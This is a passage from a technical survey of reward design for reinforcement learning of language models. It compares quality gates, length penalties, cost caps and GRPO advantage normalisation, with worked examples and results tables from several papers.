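But Li and colleagues used a far weaker penalty for chat. If they kept that strength in this test, the jump could only reverse the order of answers with almost identical scores. It may still have mattered, because GRPO can magnify small differences when all the answers in a group score alike, but the curves don't show how often it did.

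The two rewards also differ in strength. The gated version deducts 1 − S from every answer above the threshold, while the multiplicative version deducts Q(1 − S). At a quality of 0.5, the gated deduction is twice as large, and at 0.9 it is about a tenth larger. This difference could explain some of the excessive shortening. Weakening the gated penalty until both methods produced answers of the same length would show whether the threshold itself lowers quality.

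This gate also differs from a usual floor because an answer below the threshold keeps its full quality score. A floor that gave no reward below 0.7 would not reward the model for dropping from 0.71 to 0.69. The experiment is therefore better evidence against switching on a penalty at a threshold than against withholding reward below a threshold.

Even that kind of switch does not always fail. RecGPT-Mobile's gated arms applied one to a graded score and still ended with higher quality than training on quality alone. One difference is that RecGPT-Mobile's penalty stopped once an answer was within the length budget, while the penalty in Li and colleagues' test kept favoring shorter answers.

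### Does a gate have to be smooth?

Verma recommends a smooth gate, based on experience with a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. The model's first reward was additive. It was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answer's words match the correct answer, plus credit for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

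By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum length in case answers were being cut off, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The replacement multiplies the extra terms, whose sum is B, by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot B$$

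The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore receives no credit for good search habits and no penalty for its tool calls. The gate also scales penalties, so when B is negative, a better answer receives a larger share of the penalty. A higher F1 still raises the total reward as long as B is above about −1.08.

Verma then removed parts of the design one at a time. Training on F1 alone led to excessive tool calls and collapse. Training without the gate didn't collapse but gave worse results, and a gate with a constant value did worst of all. These results support linking the extra terms to correctness when the reward includes a real penalty. None of the tests used a hard gate, so they can't show that a smooth one is better. The book is also inconsistent about whether the gate was smooth, since a later table describes the design that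 worked as "full gating (hard)".

Verma's case for smoothness therefore rests on an argument. A hard gate makes the reward jump, which is supposed to make updates unstable, while a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO and other policy-gradient methods do not differentiate the reward. They maximize the expected reward, J, which is the reward of each possible output y weighted by its probability under the policy π with parameters θ:

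$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The derivative applies only to the model's probabilities, and the reward R(y) is a number that multiplies it. If an output passes the gate with probability p and earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the expected reward is p, which changes smoothly with the model's parameters. F1 is not a smooth function of the output either, because the model can change its answer only by whole tokens.

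A better argument for a smooth gate is that it can rank outputs that a hard gate scores the same. If two answers both have an F1 of 0.5 but one makes better use of the retrieved text, a smooth gate rewards that difference, while a hard gate set at full correctness does not. This advantage is fairly small in Verma's reward because F1 also counts outside the gate. Even with a hard gate on the extra terms, a nearly correct answer would earn more than a completely wrong one.

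### How far should the reward fall?

Hard gates can also differ in the score they give a failing output. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A valid diagram earns the average of three quality scores, each between 0 and 1. An invalid output, such as one that a program can't convert into a diagram, earns −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in another.

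The two versions differ only in the size of the penalty. Both give an invalid diagram no credit for quality, so comparing them does not show whether a hard floor does better than a graded penalty. Rombach and colleagues found that the larger penalty reduced the risk of Qwen 2.5 14B's outputs converging on one template but had no measurable effect for Llama 3.1 8B.

The training method may explain why a penalty for invalid diagrams would affect the variety of valid ones. Rombach and colleagues used Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which calculates advantages in the same way as GRPO. In a group with three valid diagrams and one invalid one, the advantages would be:

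| Output | Quality | Advantage if invalid earns 0 | Advantage if invalid earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best valid | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Middle valid | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Worst valid | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Invalid | – | −1.69 | −1.72 |

The larger penalty hardly changes the invalid diagram's advantage. It mainly brings the valid diagrams' advantages closer together, which weakens the push towards the highest-scoring kind of diagram and could help keep the outputs varied. This happens only in groups that mix valid and invalid outputs, which fits Rombach and colleagues' advice to choose the penalty according to how reliably the starting model produces valid output.

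### Why the results differ

The kind of quality score probably explains part of the disagreement. In Hero's task, a solution that breaks a constraint is useless however high its score, and a program can check the constraints exactly, so the gate separates success from failure. A continuous score has no such boundary, and outputs just above and just below a chosen threshold may be almost equally good.

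Errors in the quality score matter more with a hard floor. Suppose the floor is 0.70, two answers have true qualities of 0.71 and 0.69, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each answer has a 42% chance of landing on the wrong side of the floor. If the errors are independent, both land on the wrong side 18% of the time, and the worse answer then earns at least 0.70 while the better one earns nothing. A graded penalty usually creates a smaller gap between their rewards, but a penalty steep enough to rule out near misses also magnifies the judge's errors. At a steepness of 6, for example, an error of 0.05 can change the reward by 0.30.

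Converting continuous scores to pass or fail can also help. Weng and colleagues nearly eliminated GR³'s reversed advantages this way. A threshold removes small differences in quality within each group, along with any useful information they contain.

The experiments differ in what the gate does as well as in the type of score. Hero's gate withholds the solution's score from invalid outputs, while the gate that Li and colleagues tested exempts weak answers from a penalty and leaves their quality score intact. Either difference could explain why one gate succeeded and the other failed.

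Coding tasks would allow a cleaner test than any of these experiments ran, because the same test suite can score a program both by whether it passes every test and by the share it passes. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a token penalty and a hard floor, and other copies with graded penalties of several strengths. They could do this with each kind of score, using several seeds each time, and compare quality at equal token counts.

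## Why does the training algorithm change the result?

GRPO trains the model on advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This rescaling can give a tiny weight on cost as much effect as a large one, and it can leave a hard floor with no effect.

### When every answer is correct

Suppose a group contains four correct answers with costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each earns 1 − λC. The mean reward is 1 − 0.5λ and the standard deviation is about 0.224λ, so the advantage of each answer is

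$$A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda C_i)-(1-0.5\lambda)}{0.224\,\lambda} = \frac{0.5-C_i}{0.224}$$

The weight on cost has cancelled. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive λ. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the cancellation breaks down if λ is small enough to be comparable with it.)

One wrong answer brings λ back. In the lower half of this table, the answer that costs 0.8 is wrong and earns nothing:

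| Group | λ | Cost 0.2 | Cost 0.4 | Cost 0.6 | Cost 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All correct | 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| One wrong | 0.01 | 0.582 | 0.577 | 0.573 | −1.73 |
| One wrong | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.577 | 0.529 | −1.73 |

In the mixed group, the gap between the answers with unweighted penalties of 0.2 and 0.6 is about 0.01 at the smaller weight and 0.1 at the larger one, roughly as a designer would expect. In the all-correct group, the gap is 1.79 at both weights.

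All-correct groups are common on easy prompts. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, only 0.3% of its groups of 16 are all correct. At 95% the share is 44%, and at 99% it is 85%. GRPO also gives these groups as much influence as any other, because the squared advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all. On a question the model almost always gets right, most of the training signal therefore comes from the efficiency penalty, however small λ is. The pressure to be efficient grows as the model improves, even if λ stays the same.

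A multiplicative reward has the same problem. GR³, the reward by Li and colleagues, gives the four answers advantages of 1.43, 0.35, −0.53 and −1.25 at the penalty strength for mathematics. At the strength for chat, about 250 times weaker, it gives them 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* proves that the weight on length cancels when a group consists of two wrong answers. In its experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned a bonus for short correct answers, and some runs added a length term for wrong answers. With a weight of only 0.01 on that term, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901.

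The paper attributes the collapse to the length term applied to wrong answers, but its evidence is mixed. One of the two runs without that term also collapsed, to 59.6% accuracy, and its answers had shortened at almost the same rate over the first 600 steps. The published formula also deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the opposite of what the paper's analysis assumes. The bonus for short correct answers could have caused the collapse by itself, since its weight cancels whenever the whole group is correct. That bonus doesn't always cause a collapse, because the other run without the term kept 84.4% accuracy at 2,255 tokens.

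No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so advantages can't grow without limit as lengths converge, although the paper also argues that they do. The danger is that a difference of a few tokens can produce the same advantage as a difference of thousands.

### When every output fails

A hard floor creates the opposite problem when all four outputs fall below it. They all earn 0, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing about quality or cost from that group.

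*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures, if each succeeds with probability p:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the model succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of 16 responses and 47% in a group of 64. A hard floor therefore provides the least information on the prompts where the model has the most to learn.

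Groups without a signal are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups produced no update when a 9-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K in groups of four. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), the share sometimes reached 90%.

Verma recommends logging, from the first step of training, the share of groups with no variation in reward. An efficiency reward can make that number misleading. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives the variance of the sum of an accuracy reward and a diversity reward. When accuracy doesn't vary, all the variance comes from the diversity reward. An additive token penalty has the same effect, since answers rarely have exactly the same length. Almost every group then appears informative, even if the model is learning only to write less. Developers should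 therefore log the variation in the quality score separately.

### Restoring a signal on hard prompts

**Partial credit** can give different failures different scores. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a model that earned credit only if its answer matched the answer key exactly. In groups of four, this part of the reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. Scoring answers by word overlap fixed the problem immediately, and by step 5 the average score was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If that was also the standard deviation within a typical group, a 0.03 difference in word overlap would change the advantage by one unit, so scoring errors would matter a great deal.

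Partial credit can also be based on the model's internal activations. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks wrong answers by how closely the activations match the pattern the model shows on correct answers. Any partial credit for a failing output must stay below the lowest reward for a passing one, or the model can again do better by failing.

**Easier prompts** raise the success rate. If a hint raises it from 1% to 20%, the share of mixed groups, in groups of 16 attempts, rises from 15% to 97%. The chemistry project instead kept a buffer of problems that had recently produced mixed groups and drew part of each batch from it, removing a problem once every attempt at it earned the same reward.

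**Supervised training before reinforcement learning** has a similar effect. A model that has already learned from examples of good work is more likely to clear the quality floor at least once per group. The SlimSearcher agent, for example, first learned from successful searches.

**Filtering** discards uninformative groups and samples new ones. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). If 90% of groups are uninformative, filling a batch takes about ten times as many attempts. Filtering avoids wasted updates, but the model learns nothing from the discarded prompts, including the hard ones. The share of uninformative groups varies widely between tasks, so filtering can also change the balance of the training data.

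When the reward includes efficiency, the designer can filter groups by total reward or by quality alone. Filtering by total reward keeps groups in which every answer is correct, because those answers still differ in efficiency, while filtering by quality removes them. Li and colleagues removed groups in which every answer had the maximum quality score. Their 7-billion-parameter model still learned to write shorter answers to fairly easy problems, evidently because groups with mixed quality scores provided enough training signal. On MATH500 it averaged 1,764 tokens with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 5,006 tokens and 92.1% for GRPO without a length penalty.

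### Additive and multiplicative rewards after normalisation

Li and colleagues support GR³ with two propositions about what happens to the length signal under GRPO. Let S be a score that is higher for shorter answers, and let a bar denote the group's mean. An additive reward is Q + λS. Subtracting its mean gives

$$R-\bar R = (Q-\bar Q) + \lambda\,(S-\bar S)$$

The length signal, S − S̄, enters at a fixed strength λ, whether the answer is good or bad.

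A multiplicative reward is QS. Its mean is Q̄S̄ plus the covariance of Q and S, which measures how far quality and shortness rise and fall together. Replacing S with S̄ + (S − S̄) and subtracting the mean gives

$$R-\bar R = \bar S\,(Q-\bar Q) + Q\,(S-\bar S) - \mathrm{cov}(Q,S)$$

The covariance is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The strength of the length signal is now the answer's own quality.

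In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues found that additive length penalties lowered the quality score at every λ they tried, while the multiplicative reward did not.

The protection depends on quality varying within the group. Suppose every answer scores 0.1. The reward is then 0.1 × S, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1 just as it cancelled λ. A group of uniformly poor answers therefore gets the full length signal unless every score is exactly zero, although Li and colleagues remark that length control is weak when rewards are low.

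### Why some correct answers get negative advantages

Li and colleagues show that it can be impossible to give every correct answer a positive advantage, which a designer might want so that training never discourages a correct answer. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If every answer in a group is correct, the longest one earns less than the group's mean reward, so its advantage is negative however small the length penalty.

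They extend the argument to groups in which nearly every answer is correct, but there the size of the penalty matters. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct and the wrong one earns nothing. At GR³'s setting for mathematics, α = 0.33, a correct answer gets a negative advantage if it is more than about 27% longer than average and the other answers are similar in length. At α = 0.05, a correct answer twice the average length still gets a positive advantage.

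Instead of protecting every correct answer, Li and colleagues protect a typical one. They require that an answer with the group's highest quality and average length earn at least the group's mean reward:

$$\frac{Q_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \bar R$$

In a short trial at the start of training, they measure how often this condition holds for different values of α, then choose the largest value for which it holds in at least 99.9% of groups. They filter out groups where all answers have the maximum score and their lengths differ, because the condition always fails there. The curve 1/(1 + αz), where z is relative length, is convex, so short answers gain more than long ones lose, and the mean reward is higher than the reward for a correct answer of average length. In the group of four at α = 0.33, these rewards are 0.761 and 0.752.

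Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its quality gains. In tests by Weng and colleagues, every penalty met the condition in at least 99.9% of groups, but at α = 0.6 the model kept only 45% of the improvement it would have gained from training on quality alone.

### Over-compression on easy prompts

Arora and Zanette's reward, which shortened easy answers too much, penalises a correct answer according to

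$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{L-\bar L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where L is the answer's length and σ_L is the standard deviation of lengths in the group. Li and colleagues blame the division by σ_L, which shrinks as answers to easy questions converge. If it falls from 1,000 tokens to 10, each extra token near the average costs 100 times as much.

This account fits mixed groups well. In an all-correct group, however, GRPO makes a similar division itself, so tiny differences in length would carry large advantages even without σ_L in the reward. Li and colleagues' own results suggest that the weight had little effect on length:

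| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Tokens on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

Making the weight 20 times larger increased the reduction in answer length on MATH500 only from 77% to 78%, but accuracy fell much further. On AIME, the larger weight shortened answers less.

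*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) proposes a penalty that becomes milder as answers get longer. It has almost no effect on correct answers of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens but gives clearly different rewards to correct answers of 300 to 600. GRPO's normalisation would remove this contrast in groups where every answer is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation would make the small penalty differences between long answers as large as those between short ones.

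### Comparing correct answers with each other

Peng and colleagues identify two faults in ordinary length penalties, and call one of them the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct and each correct one earns 1 − γL, where γ is the charge per token. Wrong answers earn nothing. Subtracting the group's mean from a correct answer's reward gives

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar L_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

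The formula compares L with n/G times the average length of correct answers, whereas a fair test of efficiency would compare it with the full average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and they average 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer of average length looks 3,000 tokens too long.

This derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and that division removes much of the effect. If all four correct answers have 4,000 tokens and γ is 0.0001, each earns 0.6 instead of 1. Their rewards lie 0.45 above the mean instead of 0.75, but the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so the advantage is 1.73 in both cases. The diluted baseline also doesn't change the difference in reward between two correct answers.

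The other fault is the mismatch between a fixed penalty and questions of varying difficulty. To fix both, Peng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for correctness and length:

1. Each answer's correctness score minus the average score of the other answers gives its correctness advantage.
2. For correct answers only, the program measures how many standard deviations each length lies from their mean, and a sigmoid turns this into a penalty between 0 and 1.
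3. Each correct answer's penalty minus the average penalty of the other correct answers gives its length advantage. Wrong answers get zero.
4. The program multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers that are correct and by a fixed weight, then subtracts it from the correctness advantage.

With 4 correct answers out of 16, the length signal has a quarter of its full strength. The method doesn't end by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the fixed weight doesn't cancel. But the second step divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, so tiny differences in length can still count as much as large ones.

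Peng and colleagues tested the method on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, averaging over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Model 1 accuracy | Model 1 tokens | Model 2 accuracy | Model 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Linear length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Separate advantages | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

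Separate advantages beat the linear penalty by 3.9 points on both models at almost the same length. More than half of that difference came from GSM8K, the easiest benchmark.

Removing parts of the method gave less clear results. Without the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, but that contest has only 30 questions, so the difference is less than one and a half questions. When the length comparison included wrong answers, MATH500 answers grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens and accuracy barely changed. Peng and colleagues say this happened because dilution weakened the length signal, but by their derivation, dilution should make the penalty too harsh.

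### Letting quality set the sign

Weng and colleagues go further in separating quality from length. QGLAS adds its length bonus only to answers whose quality already gives them a positive advantage, so length can change the size of an update but not its sign. An answer earns the bonus if it is shorter than the average length of these answers, and the bonus reaches its maximum at half that average. The bonus is larger when the good answers are similar in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

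Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Weng and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.25. If the best answer has 2,000 tokens and the next best has 1,000, the shorter one gets a bonus of 0.15 at their main setting, which raises its advantage to 0.30, above the best answer's 0.25. QGLAS can therefore favour a slightly worse answer for being shorter, but it still encourages the best one. Such reversals affected 2% to 3.5% of pairs of good answers, mostly pairs close in quality.

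"Gain kept" is the share of the average quality improvement from training on quality alone that remains with length control. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS kept the whole gain at a length where GR³ and GRLC kept about three quarters of it. Results were similar on a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash: gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: length cut |
|---|---|---|
| QGLAS | 98.4% | 31.9% |
| GR³ | 70.2% | 33.6% |
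| GRLC | 68.3% | 31.5% |

Weng and colleagues trained the Qwen model with three random seeds, and QGLAS beat GR³ by 2.0 to 4.1 points with every seed. They trained the GLM model only once per method. Since none of these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation, the cancellation of λ can't explain the differences.

Keeping the sign of each advantage was not enough to preserve the full gain. With a fixed bonus strength, QGLAS preserved every sign but kept only 82% of the gain on Qwen3-4B. When short answers with negative advantages also received bonuses, the figure fell to 75%. Quality also suffers if the bonus is too large. When QGLAS cut length by 46%, it kept 74% of the gain.

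QGLAS works better with graded scores than with right-or-wrong ones. If every answer in a group is correct, none has a positive quality advantage, so none can earn a bonus. The method avoids runaway shortening on easy prompts, but it can't shorten answers to questions the model always gets right.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another way to stop the weight on cost from cancelling is to normalise quality and cost separately, then apply the weights:

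$$A_i = w_Q\,\frac{Q_i-\bar Q}{\sigma_Q} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

In the group of four correct answers, the quality part of the advantage is zero and the efficiency part ranges from 1.34λ to −1.34λ. At λ = 0.01, the largest advantage is therefore about 0.013 instead of 1.34.

Separate normalisation also helps in mixed groups. When a program adds rewards before normalising, the one that varies most can dominate, even if the designer meant the others to matter (*Decomposer*, 2026). Adding them first can also hide differences between answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. Ordinary GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the better answer wins on one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so winning on both gives twice the advantage of winning on one. It then normalises again across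 the whole batch, so λ would still cancel if every answer in the batch were correct.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also preserve λ, but it can stop a model from learning a minor objective. When Liu, Dong and colleagues did this for a small model learning to call tools, none of its outputs followed the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO. The division magnifies small differences in reward, which may be how the model learns the format once the larger reward stops varying.

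Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, applied separate normalisation to a model that divides a task into stages and assigns the work to other models. It receives rewards for success, low cost and valid plans. They compared their full method with a version that adds the rewards before normalising and another with no reward for low cost:

| Training | Mathematics | Simulated environments | Research questions |
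|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation | 52.3 (6,200 tokens) | 66.5 (3,300) | 14.2 (10,400) |
| Rewards added first | 50.5 (7,200 tokens) | 64.5 (3,500) | 12.9 (10,900) |
| No cost reward | 50.6 (11,300 tokens) | 65.1 (5,700) | 13.5 (12,900) |

Normalising the rewards separately raised performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points compared with adding them before normalising. It also lowered token use, though some of those differences are within the reported variation. Adding the rewards first saved tokens but performed slightly worse than training without a cost reward, a loss that separate normalisation avoided.

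However, separate normalisation does not replace a gate. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 points under either GRPO or GDPO. The model apparently learned the easier objective first, whatever its weight. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a larger effect:

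| Method | Length reward for any answer | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% accuracy, 2.1% over limit | 53.3% accuracy, 29.2% over limit |
| GDPO | 53.1% accuracy, 0.2% over limit | 57.7% accuracy, 12.3% over limit |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Only the version with both a gate and separate normalisation improved on that accuracy. On MATH, where the model already scored above 93%, all four versions were within a point of each other.

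## What happens when the hard limit is on cost instead of quality?

A cost cap withholds reward from work that uses too many resources, just as a quality floor withholds it from poor work. Designers usually combine a cap with a correctness check, since a cap alone would reward short wrong answers. The strictest version gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for everything else, so a correct answer one token over the limit gets the same reward as a wrong one.

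| Answer | Floor with a small length penalty | Strict cap | Cap with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | Close to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, over the limit | Lower, but above 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a short attempt at a problem fits within the limit and succeeds with probability p_short, while a long attempt exceeds the limit and succeeds with probability p_long. If a correct answer over the limit earns r, the long attempt has the higher expected reward only when

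$$r > \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

If the short attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the long one 80%, r has to exceed 0.5 for the long attempt to have the higher average reward. When r is 0, the short attempt has the higher average reward even if it succeeds once in a hundred tries and the long one almost always succeeds.

### A cap that only tightens

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, varied r while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Each problem has its own cap. The program records the length of the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that problem during training, L*, and allows 10% more:

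$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if correct and } L \le 1.1\,L^* \\ r & \text{if correct and } L > 1.1\,L^* \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the record is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it uses at most 1,100 tokens and r if it uses more. A correct answer shorter than the record lowers the record, which can never rise again.

| Reward for a correct answer over the cap (r) | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
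|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0.5 (default) | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |

When long correct answers earned no credit, the model lost almost half of its accuracy on MATH500 and nearly three quarters on AIME. When they earned half credit, it slightly exceeded its original accuracy on both while using less than half the tokens.

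Bian and colleagues prefer an r of 0.5 over 0.7 partly because of a measure they call intelligence per token, which divides accuracy by answer length. The default setting scores 23.3 and the 0.7 setting scores 14.7, but the collapsed model, which gets most MATH500 problems wrong, scores highest at 61.4. A developer who chose r by this measure would therefore choose the collapsed model.

The cap in this experiment is unusually strict because it is set at the shortest length ever achieved. In a preliminary run, the average record fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 within 55 training steps, while the average answer shortened only from about 8,000 to 6,300. One lucky guess with little reasoning can set a record the model cannot reliably match, and at r = 0 most correct answers would then earn nothing. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against this kind of strict cap, but weaker evidence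 against a fixed and more generous one.

Bian and colleagues also changed the advantage formula. They subtract the group's mean reward as usual, then divide by the number of correct answers instead of the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight answers and r is 0.5:

- If only two are correct, one within the cap and one over it, their advantages are 0.41 and 0.16. Each wrong answer gets −0.09, so training encourages both correct answers.
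- If all eight are correct and half are within the cap, the short ones get 0.03 and the long ones −0.03. GRPO would give them 1 and −1, whatever the value of r.

The formula therefore puts most of the training pressure on correctness when a problem is hard and limits the pressure to be brief when the problem is easy. When Bian and colleagues restored the standard deviation, answers became 32% to 83% longer and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 49.8% to 48.5%, though accuracy on AIME rose from 28.8% to 35.4%.

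### One fixed cap for easy and hard problems

Li and colleagues compared GR³, their multiplicative reward, with fixed caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cap of 8,000 | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Cap of 4,000 | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
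| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

On MATH500, both caps cut answer length by at least half and changed accuracy by less than a point. On AIME, they lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Li and colleagues explain that a single limit suppresses reasoning that hard problems need. Their GR³ penalty compares each answer's length with that of other answers to the same problem, so it allows longer answers on AIME.

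These results are far milder than ExpThink's collapse, even though a correct answer over the limit earns nothing extra. A fixed cap stops rewarding shorter answers once they fit within it, whereas ExpThink's record keeps moving ahead of the model.

### Is the cap or the optimiser to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, short for "Doing Length Penalty Right", argue that the losses come from the training algorithm and not from the cap. They gave zero reward to any answer above 4,000 tokens and identified three problems with training on this reward:

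- **Noisy advantages.** Cutting off answers makes rewards vary more within a group, which they argue biases GRPO's advantages. They divide by a standard deviation taken across the whole batch instead.
- **Too little exploration.** GRPO's clip blocks updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. They raise the upper clipping limit so that the model can still learn from these tokens.
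- **Missing signal.** At the start of training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. They filter out groups in which every answer earns the same reward, as DAPO does.

With plain GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME kept falling as answers shortened. Normalising across the batch recovered about 3 points at a similar length, and the full recipe recovered the rest. This supports the claim that the optimiser caused at least part of the loss. The final results, with a cap of 4,000 tokens for the two smaller models and 6,000 for the largest, were:

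| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, MATH | 84.3% | 87.0% | 5,500 | 1,652 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.8% | 34.4% | 16,916 | 3,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| Nemotron 8B, MATH | 95.4% | 95.0% | 3,069 | 1,843 |
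| Nemotron 8B, AIME 2024 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 9,899 | 3,867 |

Liu and colleagues attribute Nemotron's losses to public training data that was too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the AIME accuracy without further training by taking the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights, scaling them to 70% and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens, losing some of the token savings.

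The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare their capped model with the model before training, whereas Li and colleagues compare theirs with one trained without a cap. With a 4,000-token cap, Li and colleagues' model scored 32.5% on AIME and 86.5% on MATH500, close to DLER's results for the 1.5B model at similar lengths. If both teams started from that model, as seems likely, training with the cap preserved its existing accuracy but gave up more than half of the roughly 11 points that uncapped training would have added on AIME.

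In DLER's tests, the choice of penalty mattered less than the recipe. When Liu and colleagues combined the recipe with other length penalties, the results fell on roughly the same trade-off curve between quality and length. The plain cap also took the least compute to train with, because the program can stop generating as soon as an answer reaches the limit.

### Cutting answers off or letting them finish

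A program can enforce a 4,000-token cap by stopping the model at 4,000 tokens, or by letting it finish and giving zero reward to anything longer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, compared the two on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that stopping at the cap gave a better balance of accuracy and length. With the second method, the model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but training gave zero reward to complete, correct solutions longer than 4,000. Wu and colleagues think this taught the model that short answers are correct.

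They also tried leaving some answers out of the update instead of giving them a reward of zero. Leaving out correct answers over the cap raised accuracy but made answers somewhat longer. When they left out all wrong answers, the only remaining contrast was between short and long correct answers, and the model eventually stopped reasoning.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Training was stable on problems that the model solved in more than half of its attempts, but length and accuracy collapsed on harder ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the scarcity of rewarded answers, a problem that GRPO worsens by giving rare successes more weight. If the only success in a group is a short guess, training strongly reinforces guessing.

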